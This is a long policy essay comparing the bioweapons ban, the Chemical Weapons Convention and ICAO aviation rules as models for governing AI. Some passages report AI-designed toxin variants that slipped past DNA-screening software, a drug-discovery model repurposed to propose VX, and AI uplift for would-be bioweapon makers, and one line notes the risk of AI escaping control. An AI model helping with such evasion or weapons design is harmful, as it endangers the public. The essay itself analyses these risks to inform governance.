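On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no amendment could fix it. Its negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that a system designed for chemical weapons would fail in biology. The immediate ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, so inspectors can list them all and visit regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States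 alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would therefore have visited a random selection from an almost random list of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley also thought the visits could expose company secrets and American defences against biological attack.

Mahley's numbers are a serious objection to a system meant to catch every violator, but a weaker one if the aim is more modest. According to Harris, the Clinton White House had favoured binding transparency measures to raise the risk and cost of cheating, which does not require inspectors to find every site. Occasional visits would probably miss one small laboratory, but they might well have made it harder to hide a programme with dozens of institutes.

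The United States took most of the blame, but other countries were obstacles too. Harris reports that China and the more radical non-aligned states wanted to abolish export controls, while Russia tried to narrow what the treaty prohibits. The session ended on 18 August without even an agreed report (Acronym Institute, 2001).

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. By February 2026, CBW Events reported, they had agreed that the review conference due in 2027 should set up another group, on compliance and verification, but they disagree about its scope. The United States wants it to focus on the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, while some other countries want it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share technology. The United States has also questioned references to legally binding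 measures.

By the end of their August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the working group's report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of it binds any government until delegates agree on the rest. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on technology transfers among the issues still in dispute. The last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, it will lead to another round of talks about verification, and inspections will still be some years away at best.

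### Whether the ban worked anyway

CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit for keeping biological weapons less widespread than many observers feared. There is a reasonable case for this. The United States once acknowledged having a biological weapons programme, and no government does today. A state that wants these weapons must conceal the work, which makes it harder to recruit scientists, share results and train troops, and any defector can expose it. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds for their protests to Moscow.

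In the late 1980s American officials claimed that the number of countries with biological weapons programmes had risen from four to ten since the treaty was concluded. Harris notes that almost all of the ten had signed or ratified it. In recent years American compliance reports have named only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes. Both counts are intelligence estimates of secret activity, so the apparent decline could reflect fewer programmes, better concealment or a different standard of proof.

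It is also hard to know what states would have done without the treaty. Germ weapons act slowly, can infect the attacker's own side and add little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. The United States gave them up before the treaty existed, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. The ban probably had the most effect on governments that were only mildly interested in these weapons.

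### Denial around the treaty

Governments have added narrower controls on germs, equipment and DNA, but these are harder to enforce than controls on uranium. As Harris explains, germs reproduce, so a thief needs only a small sample and an inspector learns little by measuring stocks. Most germs can also be found in nature.

The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, has coordinated export controls on biological items since 1992. Its members require licences for listed germs, toxins and equipment, and consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused. By 2016 the group had 42 countries and listed 90 human and animal pathogens. Its controls can block purchases like those Iraq made from Western companies in the 1980s, but they do much less to stop a country that has its own biotechnology industry or can buy from suppliers outside the group.

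Other rules limit who may possess dangerous pathogens. American laboratories must register to hold pathogens on an official list, and the government vets the people who handle those pathogens. Congress tightened these rules after someone posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. The rules make it difficult for an outsider to order a dangerous pathogen by mail. They offer less protection against insiders, and the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory.

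Made-to-order DNA offers a newer route to biological weapons, because a skilled customer might use it to recreate a dangerous virus without obtaining a sample. In 2009 major American and European suppliers began voluntarily checking orders against known dangerous sequences. A supplier outside the scheme can still fill an order that the others refuse, and the screening software may not recognise an unfamiliar sequence. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* a computer study in which AI design tools rewrote known toxins so that some screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

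### Aum Shinrikyo and practical skill

Getting hold of a germ is only part of the work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had ample money, trained scientists and several years with little police interference. From 1990 it tried to make and spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from either effort. Scientists later found that the anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines. (The cult had more success with chemistry, and killed people with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995.)

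Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of Aum for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security. The researchers stressed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a document. Aum's failure is one case, and the cult was badly run in other ways. But if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, they fit the same explanation, since their sender had spent decades working with the bacteria.

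AI might supply some of the coaching that Aum lacked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that a system that helps researchers analyse biological data may also lower the barriers to harmful experiments. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on questions about practical laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. In a 2026 study by Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

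Evidence from real laboratories is weaker. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus research. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. But the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The trial therefore cannot rule out a substantial effect, and the models it tested are well behind those of late 2026.

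AI may also extend what experts can do. In August 2026 the chair of the treaty's working group cited reports of AI-designed viruses unlike any seen in nature. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They had a well-equipped laboratory and years of training, so their success is weak evidence of what a group like Aum could do.

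### The comparison with AI

Biology resembles AI in several ways that nuclear technology does not. Knowledge spreads through papers and databases, small laboratories can do important work, and the civilian benefits are too large for governments to give up the whole field. A thief also needs only one sample of a germ or one file of model weights.

The resemblance is weaker for the training of advanced models. Mahley objected that inspectors would face tens of thousands of ordinary-looking sites. The large data centres used for training are fewer and easier to find, more like the chemical plants that Mahley thought inspectors could list and visit, so training looks easier to inspect than biology. But once a developer releases a model's weights, people can run or modify the model on much smaller systems, and inspectors would face something like the problem Mahley described.

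AI is harder to control than biology in one important respect. A group that steals a germ still needs people who can grow and handle it, whereas a stolen AI model, if capable, supplies much of the necessary skill itself, although the group still needs chips to run it. The practical difficulty that defeated Aum has helped the biological ban work, but such difficulty would do less to support a ban on dangerous AI models.

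## The inspected ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, combines denial with governance. It denies chemical weapons to every member but lets members keep a chemical industry if they declare the relevant plants and admit inspectors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague when the treaty took effect in April 1997. The treaty has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

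### A ban based on purpose

The convention uses the same test of purpose as the uninspected ban on biological weapons. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry, farming, medicine or testing gas masks. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the office that administers the treaty in India, says this objective condition guards against false claims about intent. For example, a laboratory that says it is testing gas masks may well be telling the truth if it has a gram of the nerve agent sarin, but not if it has ten tonnes.

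The definition also covers chemicals that are not on any list. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it is a chemical weapon if an air force drops it on a village to choke people.

### Lists and quantities

Inspectors cannot visit every place that handles toxic chemicals. The treaty therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets yearly quantities above which a government must declare a plant and inspectors may visit it.

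| Category | Examples | Declaration | Routine inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | Nearly all production, except research laboratories making under 100 grams | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses, but no large-scale commercial production | Thiodiglycol | Usually above 1 tonne | Usually above 10 tonnes |
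| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides and plastics ingredients | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 for some types | Above 200 tonnes |

No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, even for permitted purposes. The last category covers ordinary plants whose equipment could make weapons after some changes.

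### One chemical from factory to inspection

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol as a solvent in inks and dyes, but it is also the immediate precursor of mustard gas. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling it to Iraq in the 1980s.

Suppose a factory in a member country makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year for ink companies. It reports its output to the national authority, the office that each member must set up to carry out the treaty domestically. In India, according to a legal text on Indian Kanoon, companies that make such chemicals must register, and the authority checks that their figures are accurate and complete. The government then declares to the OPCW how much the factory made and for what purpose.

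Because 40 tonnes is above the ten-tonne threshold, OPCW inspectors can visit, normally with 48 hours' notice and for up to four days. They check the company's records of production, sales and stock against its declaration, much as nuclear inspectors do with uranium. They also tour the plant and may take samples to check that nobody has made mustard gas there. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events, although companies have little choice about taking part. India's NACWC warns that obstructing or delaying an inspection is an offence there.

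The factory may export thiodiglycol only to other member countries. Both governments report the trade, so the OPCW can compare their figures.

Any member with serious suspicions about another can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in that member's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. The host can still protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". Under this procedure, the host may cover equipment, log off computers, limit access to rooms the inspectors choose at random, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals.

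### What the inspectors have done

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and have destroyed all of them under OPCW supervision, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The United States, the last of eight countries with declared stockpiles, finished in July 2023. The treaty's deadline was 2007, with one possible extension to 2012. Members also declared 97 weapons factories, destroying 74 and converting 23 to peaceful production.

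Japan has not finished destroying the chemical munitions it abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. By January 2026, it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. China says Japan has already missed four deadlines and may miss the next one, in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

By August 2025 the OPCW had made 3,518 inspections related to weapons and 4,891 of civilian industry. It made 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 of them at plants making unscheduled chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014. If the number is still similar, an average site can expect a visit about once every 25 years, though plants that handle Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals are inspected far more often. When it passed 3,000 industry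 inspections, the OPCW reported that the sites were complying. That may mean inspections deter cheating, or that cheats avoid declared sites.

Nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments probably hesitate because an accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and because the accused could clean up the site and then claim that inspectors had cleared it. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) notes that members have asked for other kinds of help, including missions in Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine. In May 2025, 51 members had still not designated points of entry for inspectors.

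The OPCW's staff cannot fill this gap themselves. After allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, the director-general told members that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

### Syria

In August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, with sarin and killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the treaty under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid American air strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). It declared weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). An international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents during the country's civil war.

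The attacks continued. The Syrian air force used sarin and chlorine on the village of Latamneh in March 2017, and the government used sarin in Khan Shaykhun the following month. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, puts the death toll at about 43.

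At first, the OPCW could say only whether an attack had taken place. A joint team with the United Nations could name the attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018, members gave the OPCW its own team to identify attackers. Two years later that team blamed the Syrian air force for the Latamneh attacks, according to AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined, which was a mild penalty for gassing civilians. The United States had responded to the Khan Shaykhun and Douma attacks with air strikes.

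Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they found a hidden cache that included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* says the cache held more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, and calls Syria's original declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW thinks more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme.

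The work is difficult even when the government is willing. In January 2026 inspectors arrived at a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. By August inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026), and Syria had regained its vote. But the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that this could put such work at risk.

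The inspectors did better in Syria than this history might suggest. They never accepted the declaration as complete, and from 2014 they reported specific gaps in it. Other governments therefore knew that Syria was probably hiding something, but they could not agree on what to do, and none used its power to demand a challenge inspection.

### Novichok and the limits of a list

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after she handled a perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed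 the last of its declared stockpile, which had been the largest in the world.

The purpose rule already made it illegal to poison people with Novichoks. But the chemicals were not on any schedule, so the Schedule 1 limits and declarations did not apply to them. In November 2019 members agreed to add several groups of these agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect.

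The revised list was soon out of date. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that the OPCW found was similar to the newly listed chemicals but not listed. Navalny survived the poisoning but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Five European governments concluded in February 2026 that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

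The purpose rule has therefore kept up with new poisons much better than the schedules have. It makes an attack illegal but gives inspectors no warning of one.

### Aum Shinrikyo's sarin

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had bought the ingredients through front companies and built its own production plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so the attack was not a failure of its inspections.

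Routine inspections might not have helped, because the cult would probably not have declared its plant. The treaty protects better against such groups by requiring members to make violations of the ban a crime under their own laws. Japan did not outlaw making sarin until the month after the attack, so the police had weaker grounds to intervene beforehand. Many countries still have gaps in their laws. By the OPCW's count, only 14 of the 24 states in a UN conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction have comprehensive laws to carry out the treaty.

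### Why states and companies accepted inspections

Gas drifts with the wind, works poorly against troops with masks and suits, and forces the attacker to wear them too. These drawbacks help explain Trager's point that powerful countries preferred other weapons. Trager thinks this preference also made monitoring less essential. The history fits this account fairly well. Italy used gas in Abyssinia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, but armies did not use it in Europe during the Second World War, and neither superpower is known to have used its Cold War arsenal, according to the National Defense University. In 1990, before the treaty was finished, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

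This argument applies mainly to strong armies facing other strong armies. Iraq used gas extensively against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Assad's government in Syria kept using it long after promising to stop. Both governments evidently found it useful against people with little protection.

Even the strong states wanted limits on inspection. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. Three years later the Soviet Union accepted the idea of mandatory challenge inspections. American officials then had to think harder about protecting their own secrets, and they eventually backed a weaker version. In 1998 Congress gave the president power to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty contains no such exception.

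Chemical companies had good commercial reasons to support the treaty. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with non-members, and the main American industry association estimated that staying out could cost its companies about $600 million a year in exports. Companies also helped negotiators test the inspection procedures in advance, and the OPCW has strict rules to keep what its inspectors learn confidential. Wasil and colleagues add that the OPCW encourages countries to join by supporting peaceful chemistry.

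The trade restriction is a form of selective denial, but any country can escape it by joining and accepting the rules. This probably made industry more willing to accept inspections than a promise of general security would have.

### A purpose-based rule for AI

The chemical treaty already applies to some uses of AI. A government that uses a model to design a nerve agent for attacks is developing a chemical weapon. But the model itself is much harder to classify. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, described how they had changed software that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it favored them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including VX and other known chemical weapons, but the researchers did not make any of them.

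A ban on AI "for harmful purposes" would be difficult to enforce because a drug company and a poisoner can use the same model weights. Chemical inspectors can infer purpose from quantity, as with the ten tonnes of sarin, but a general-purpose model has no comparable indicator. The ban could still cover systems built specifically to do harm, as the treaty covers specially designed munitions. For other models, it would mostly regulate users, which offers little protection once anyone can download the weights.

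It would also fail to cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control, which could happen even if no one intended harm. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is a better precedent because it applies even to people with permitted purposes. An equivalent rule would limit who may train or run the most dangerous AI systems, and how many of those systems, whatever the developer's intentions.

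Thresholds, declarations and routine inspections should transfer fairly well to the large data centres used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours thresholds based on the number of calculations in a training run, and cites 10<sup>25</sup> as a possible initial ceiling. Under the proposal, experts would revise the limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less computing. They would need to work much faster than the chemical treaty's members, who took 22 years to change their lists. Managed access could also help, because AI companies will not want inspectors to copy their model weights. A test that shows only whether a training run broke an agreed limit would reveal less, if engineers can make one that both sides trust.

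The treaty's greatest success, the destruction of declared stockpiles, has no good equivalent for AI. Inspectors can count and weigh shells before watching a furnace destroy them. They could watch a government delete a model, but they could not reliably tell whether it had kept a copy. Rockets are far harder to hide than a copy of a model, yet finding those hidden in Syria took more than twelve years and a change of government.

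## Civil aviation and its common safety rules

Almost any country may buy airliners and fly them abroad if it follows common safety rules, which makes civil aviation the usual model for governing a dangerous technology. In the early 1930s, however, governments seriously discussed taking large aircraft away from nations.

### The plan to internationalise aircraft

Many Europeans between the world wars feared that the next war would open with bombers destroying cities. *Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes proposals from around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference to give all bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. The League would have run its own air force and airline, and countries would have kept only light aircraft.

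The plans covered airliners because these were easy to convert to military use. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Germany was an obvious worry. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it an air force, but it had an airline and an aircraft industry, and was secretly training military pilots in the Soviet Union. Its Junkers Ju 52 later served as both an airliner and a bomber.

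In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, but without much hope, according to *World police for world peace* (2009). Britain presented a plan along these lines in February 1933. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the newspaper report *Regulation of Aviation*. By June 1935 the British minister Anthony Eden saw no point in pressing for more talks (Hansard, 1935).

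Zaidi traces the idea through the UN Charter, which provided for an international air force that was never created, to the Baruch Plan for nuclear energy. The aviation plan had a weakness similar to the Baruch Plan's, because it asked rivals to give up something they would badly need if anyone cheated.

### The Chicago Convention

Delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan postwar civil aviation. The rules in the 1919 Paris Convention had limited reach, partly because aeroplanes were still regional transport for most of the 1930s, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*. By 1944 aircraft were routinely crossing oceans.

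The delegates could not agree on commercial questions. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international body to share out routes. Australia and New Zealand still favoured international ownership of the main routes. The conference left most of these questions to later bargaining between governments.

Safety was easier to agree on because every country with an airline stood to gain. A pilot flying through six countries would struggle with six sets of radio procedures and runway markings, and no government benefits from a crash. The delegates finished drafts of twelve technical annexes at the conference.

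The treaty's preamble, in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953), warns that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security", and member states promise not to misuse it. But the treaty provides no inspections to check that promise, and it exempts military aircraft. States reached agreement by leaving out the most dangerous use of the technology, so aviation is a precedent for making a civilian industry safe but offers little guidance on restraining armed forces.

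### How the rules bind

The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members. Its elected council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Each standard then takes effect, usually within months, unless a majority of members object. This is much faster than revising the chemical weapons lists, although experts may spend a couple of years drafting a standard before the council votes.

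A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may depart from it, but must tell ICAO, which informs the other members. This makes it easier for a council majority to adopt demanding rules, since a reluctant government need not block them. But other members need not recognise a state's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if the requirements behind them are less strict than ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified must carry a list of its shortcomings, and it needs permission from each foreign country it enters.

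ICAO audits governments but has no inspectors who can ground an airliner. It checks whether each state has suitable laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines. By January 2025 it had carried out audit work in 187 states, which oversee 99 percent of international air traffic, according to ICAO (2025). The auditors score each state on how fully it has implemented the required oversight. Nigeria scored 70.12 percent in 2023 and drew up plans to correct the problems. ICAO sent a team to check the results in April 2026 (allAfrica's *Nigeria*, 2026), and the score rose to 91.45 percent (Logistafrica's *Nigeria*).

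These visits are infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts 20 audit activities in 2025, with seven others postponed. At that rate, a member would wait nearly ten years for one on average. The official who runs the programme sees a need to consider time limits on old results.

The strongest pressure comes from countries with valuable markets. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It judges each country's oversight against ICAO's standards and does not rate individual airlines. If a country fails, its airlines may keep their existing American services under closer surveillance but may not add or change any, according to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*. Airlines from that country that do not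 yet fly to the United States may not start. All of these airlines can still start, add or change services by hiring aircraft and crews from a properly supervised airline.

The threat of exclusion works best on a country that expects to be let back in. Malaysia lost the top safety rating after a 2019 reassessment and had regained it by April 2025. At that time, the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh, Venezuela, Russia and a joint authority for six eastern Caribbean states in the lower category. The United States downgraded Russia in April 2022, but the downgrade had little further effect because the United States had closed its airspace to Russian aircraft a month earlier over the invasion of Ukraine.

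### One aircraft from design to foreign runway

The Airbus A350, a long-haul airliner with a fuselage made largely of carbon fibre, went through these steps:

1. **Agreeing the requirements.** Airbus launched the design in 2006 and applied to the European Union's regulator for approval. The regulator applied its existing rules for large aircraft and added special conditions where they did not fit, for example to show that a carbon-fibre fuselage would protect passengers in a crash as well as a metal one.
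2. **Testing.** Airbus bent a test wing under one and a half times the greatest load it should ever meet in service. Five test aircraft began flying from June 2013 and logged about 2,600 hours.
3. **Approving the design.** In September 2014 the regulator issued a type certificate, which covers the design. Airbus also needed approval for its factories, so that each aircraft would match that design.
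4. **Approving the individual aircraft.** Qatar Airways received the first A350 in December 2014. Qatar registered it and became responsible for its certificate of airworthiness, its crew's licences and the supervision of the airline.
5. **Flying abroad.** The first passenger flight went from Doha to Frankfurt in January 2015. Germany could accept Qatar's certificates without testing the aircraft again, although its officials could still check the documents on landing. The route itself depended on a separate agreement between governments.

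Before an American airline could register an A350, the FAA had to validate the design that the European regulator had approved. It did so in November 2014, relying on much of the European work. If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator in the country of design orders a repair and alerts the countries where the aircraft is registered. Those countries can then order the same repair or ground the aircraft.

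### From a crash to a new rule

When an aircraft crashes abroad, the country where it came down leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may take part. Under ICAO's rules, the investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents, and courts must deal with blame separately. Pilots and engineers are more likely to admit a mistake if the investigators are not trying to punish them. The same reasoning supports confidential reporting of near misses, such as the system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976.

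Investigators recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and interview witnesses. They should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. The final report may recommend changes, but regulators decide whether to make them.

Adopting new safety rules after a crash can take years, as it did after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing 228 people. The beacons on its flight recorders transmitted for about 30 days, and searchers needed almost two years to find the recorders. French investigators recommended beacons that last 90 days and better tracking of aircraft over oceans. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014, before all airlines had made these changes, and searchers have never found its main wreckage. ICAO's standards for longer-lasting beacons and regular position reports took effect in 2018.

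Many countries fail even to investigate and report accidents properly, which limits what other countries can learn from them. Only 63 percent of investigations into accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced a report in line with states' treaty obligations, according to IATA (2026), the main airline trade association. The figure was 81 percent in Russia and neighbouring states and 19 percent in Africa.

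### Why flying became safer

Commercial flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly halving every decade, as MIT News' *Study* reports. By IATA's count, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25. Even in 2025, a bad year with 394 deaths on board, airlines had only eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights.

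Barnett suggests that technology, training and regulators all contributed, but the study did not measure their separate effects. The best evidence for technology comes from comparing generations of aircraft. The newest jets have computers that stop pilots from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that these jets have a 91 percent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than the previous generation. A difference that large is hard to explain without the technology, even though Airbus sells most of the newest jets and has an interest in the result, and new aircraft may go to airlines that were already safer.

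Technology explains the differences in safety between countries much less well, because manufacturers sell the same models around the world. In 2018–22 passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Better regulation presumably accounts for some of this gap, but richer countries also have newer fleets, better airports and more experienced crews.

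Airlines have commercial reasons to be careful, since a crash drives away passengers, raises insurance costs and brings lawsuits. They also police one another to some extent through IATA, which requires its members to pass a safety audit. In 2025, airlines on its audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for other airlines. That difference probably overstates the audit's effect, because careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit.

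The causes also overlap, so it makes little sense to give rules and technology fixed shares of the credit. Engineers invented devices that warn pilots of high ground or an approaching aircraft, but regulators made airlines install them, often after a crash. The rules probably helped most by spreading improvements from careful airlines and countries to those that would otherwise have adopted them late or not at all.

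### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled. The company wanted it to feel like earlier 737s so that airlines would not have to pay for extra simulator training. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not describe it. During development Boeing made the system about four times as powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change.

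The FAA had delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, eventually including checks on MCAS. Regulators have delegated such work for decades because manufacturers employ more specialists and know their designs best. But the Boeing employees depended on a company that was racing to match a new Airbus.

The response to the first crash was the worse failure in some respects. Within weeks, investigators had identified the false sensor readings and the repeated nose-down commands. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the system that moves the tail, and Boeing began to revise the software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying, apparently expecting the new software to arrive before another crash. Even after the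 second crash, it waited three days to ground the aircraft. China had grounded it the day after the crash, and most other large markets also acted before the United States.

Mutual recognition spread the error because other regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's judgement. Many became more cautious afterwards. The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, and the European regulator did its own review and cleared the plane two months after the FAA did. A 2020 American law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and protects employees from interference when they do delegated checks.

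International audits offer limited protection against this kind of failure. The Air Current reported that an ICAO audit of the FAA found no significant safety concern while the agency was under scrutiny for its oversight of Boeing. ICAO's auditors assess whether a country's oversight system is sound, but they do not re-examine the design of particular aircraft.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

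AI Frontiers recommends ICAO as a model for AI, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows from it for a proposed body that would certify countries' oversight of AI. Aviation and AI have a good deal in common. In both industries, a few companies build the most advanced products, sell them worldwide, and understand them much better than regulators do. Losing access to the leading markets would also badly hurt many countries. The 737 MAX is therefore a useful warning about letting AI developers check their own work under commercial pressure.

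A government can also withdraw an aircraft from service quickly. An airliner is large and must land at an airport, where officials can refuse to let it take off again. Similarly, a developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own computers, either by choice or under a court order, but it can't shut off a model whose weights it has released.

Aircraft designs change slowly. The A350 took about eight years from launch to delivery, including 15 months between its first flight and its certification. The regulator must also approve any significant change to the design. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that spent 15 months testing a model might approve it just as customers stopped using it.

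Engineers can also predict much of what an aircraft will do before it flies. The usual requirement is that a failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. No test programme could show this directly. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. For the A350's 2,600 test hours, that limit would be about one failure per 870 hours, which is far too high to prove the aircraft safe.

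Engineers use calculation to estimate the risk of very rare failures. Suppose each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft can fly safely with either. The chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The calculation depends on knowing how often parts fail and whether one fault could disable both systems. Nobody can yet break down an advanced AI model into parts with known failure rates, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. Certifiers would have to rely much more on tests of behaviour, and they would need an enormous number of tests to support claims about very rare failures.

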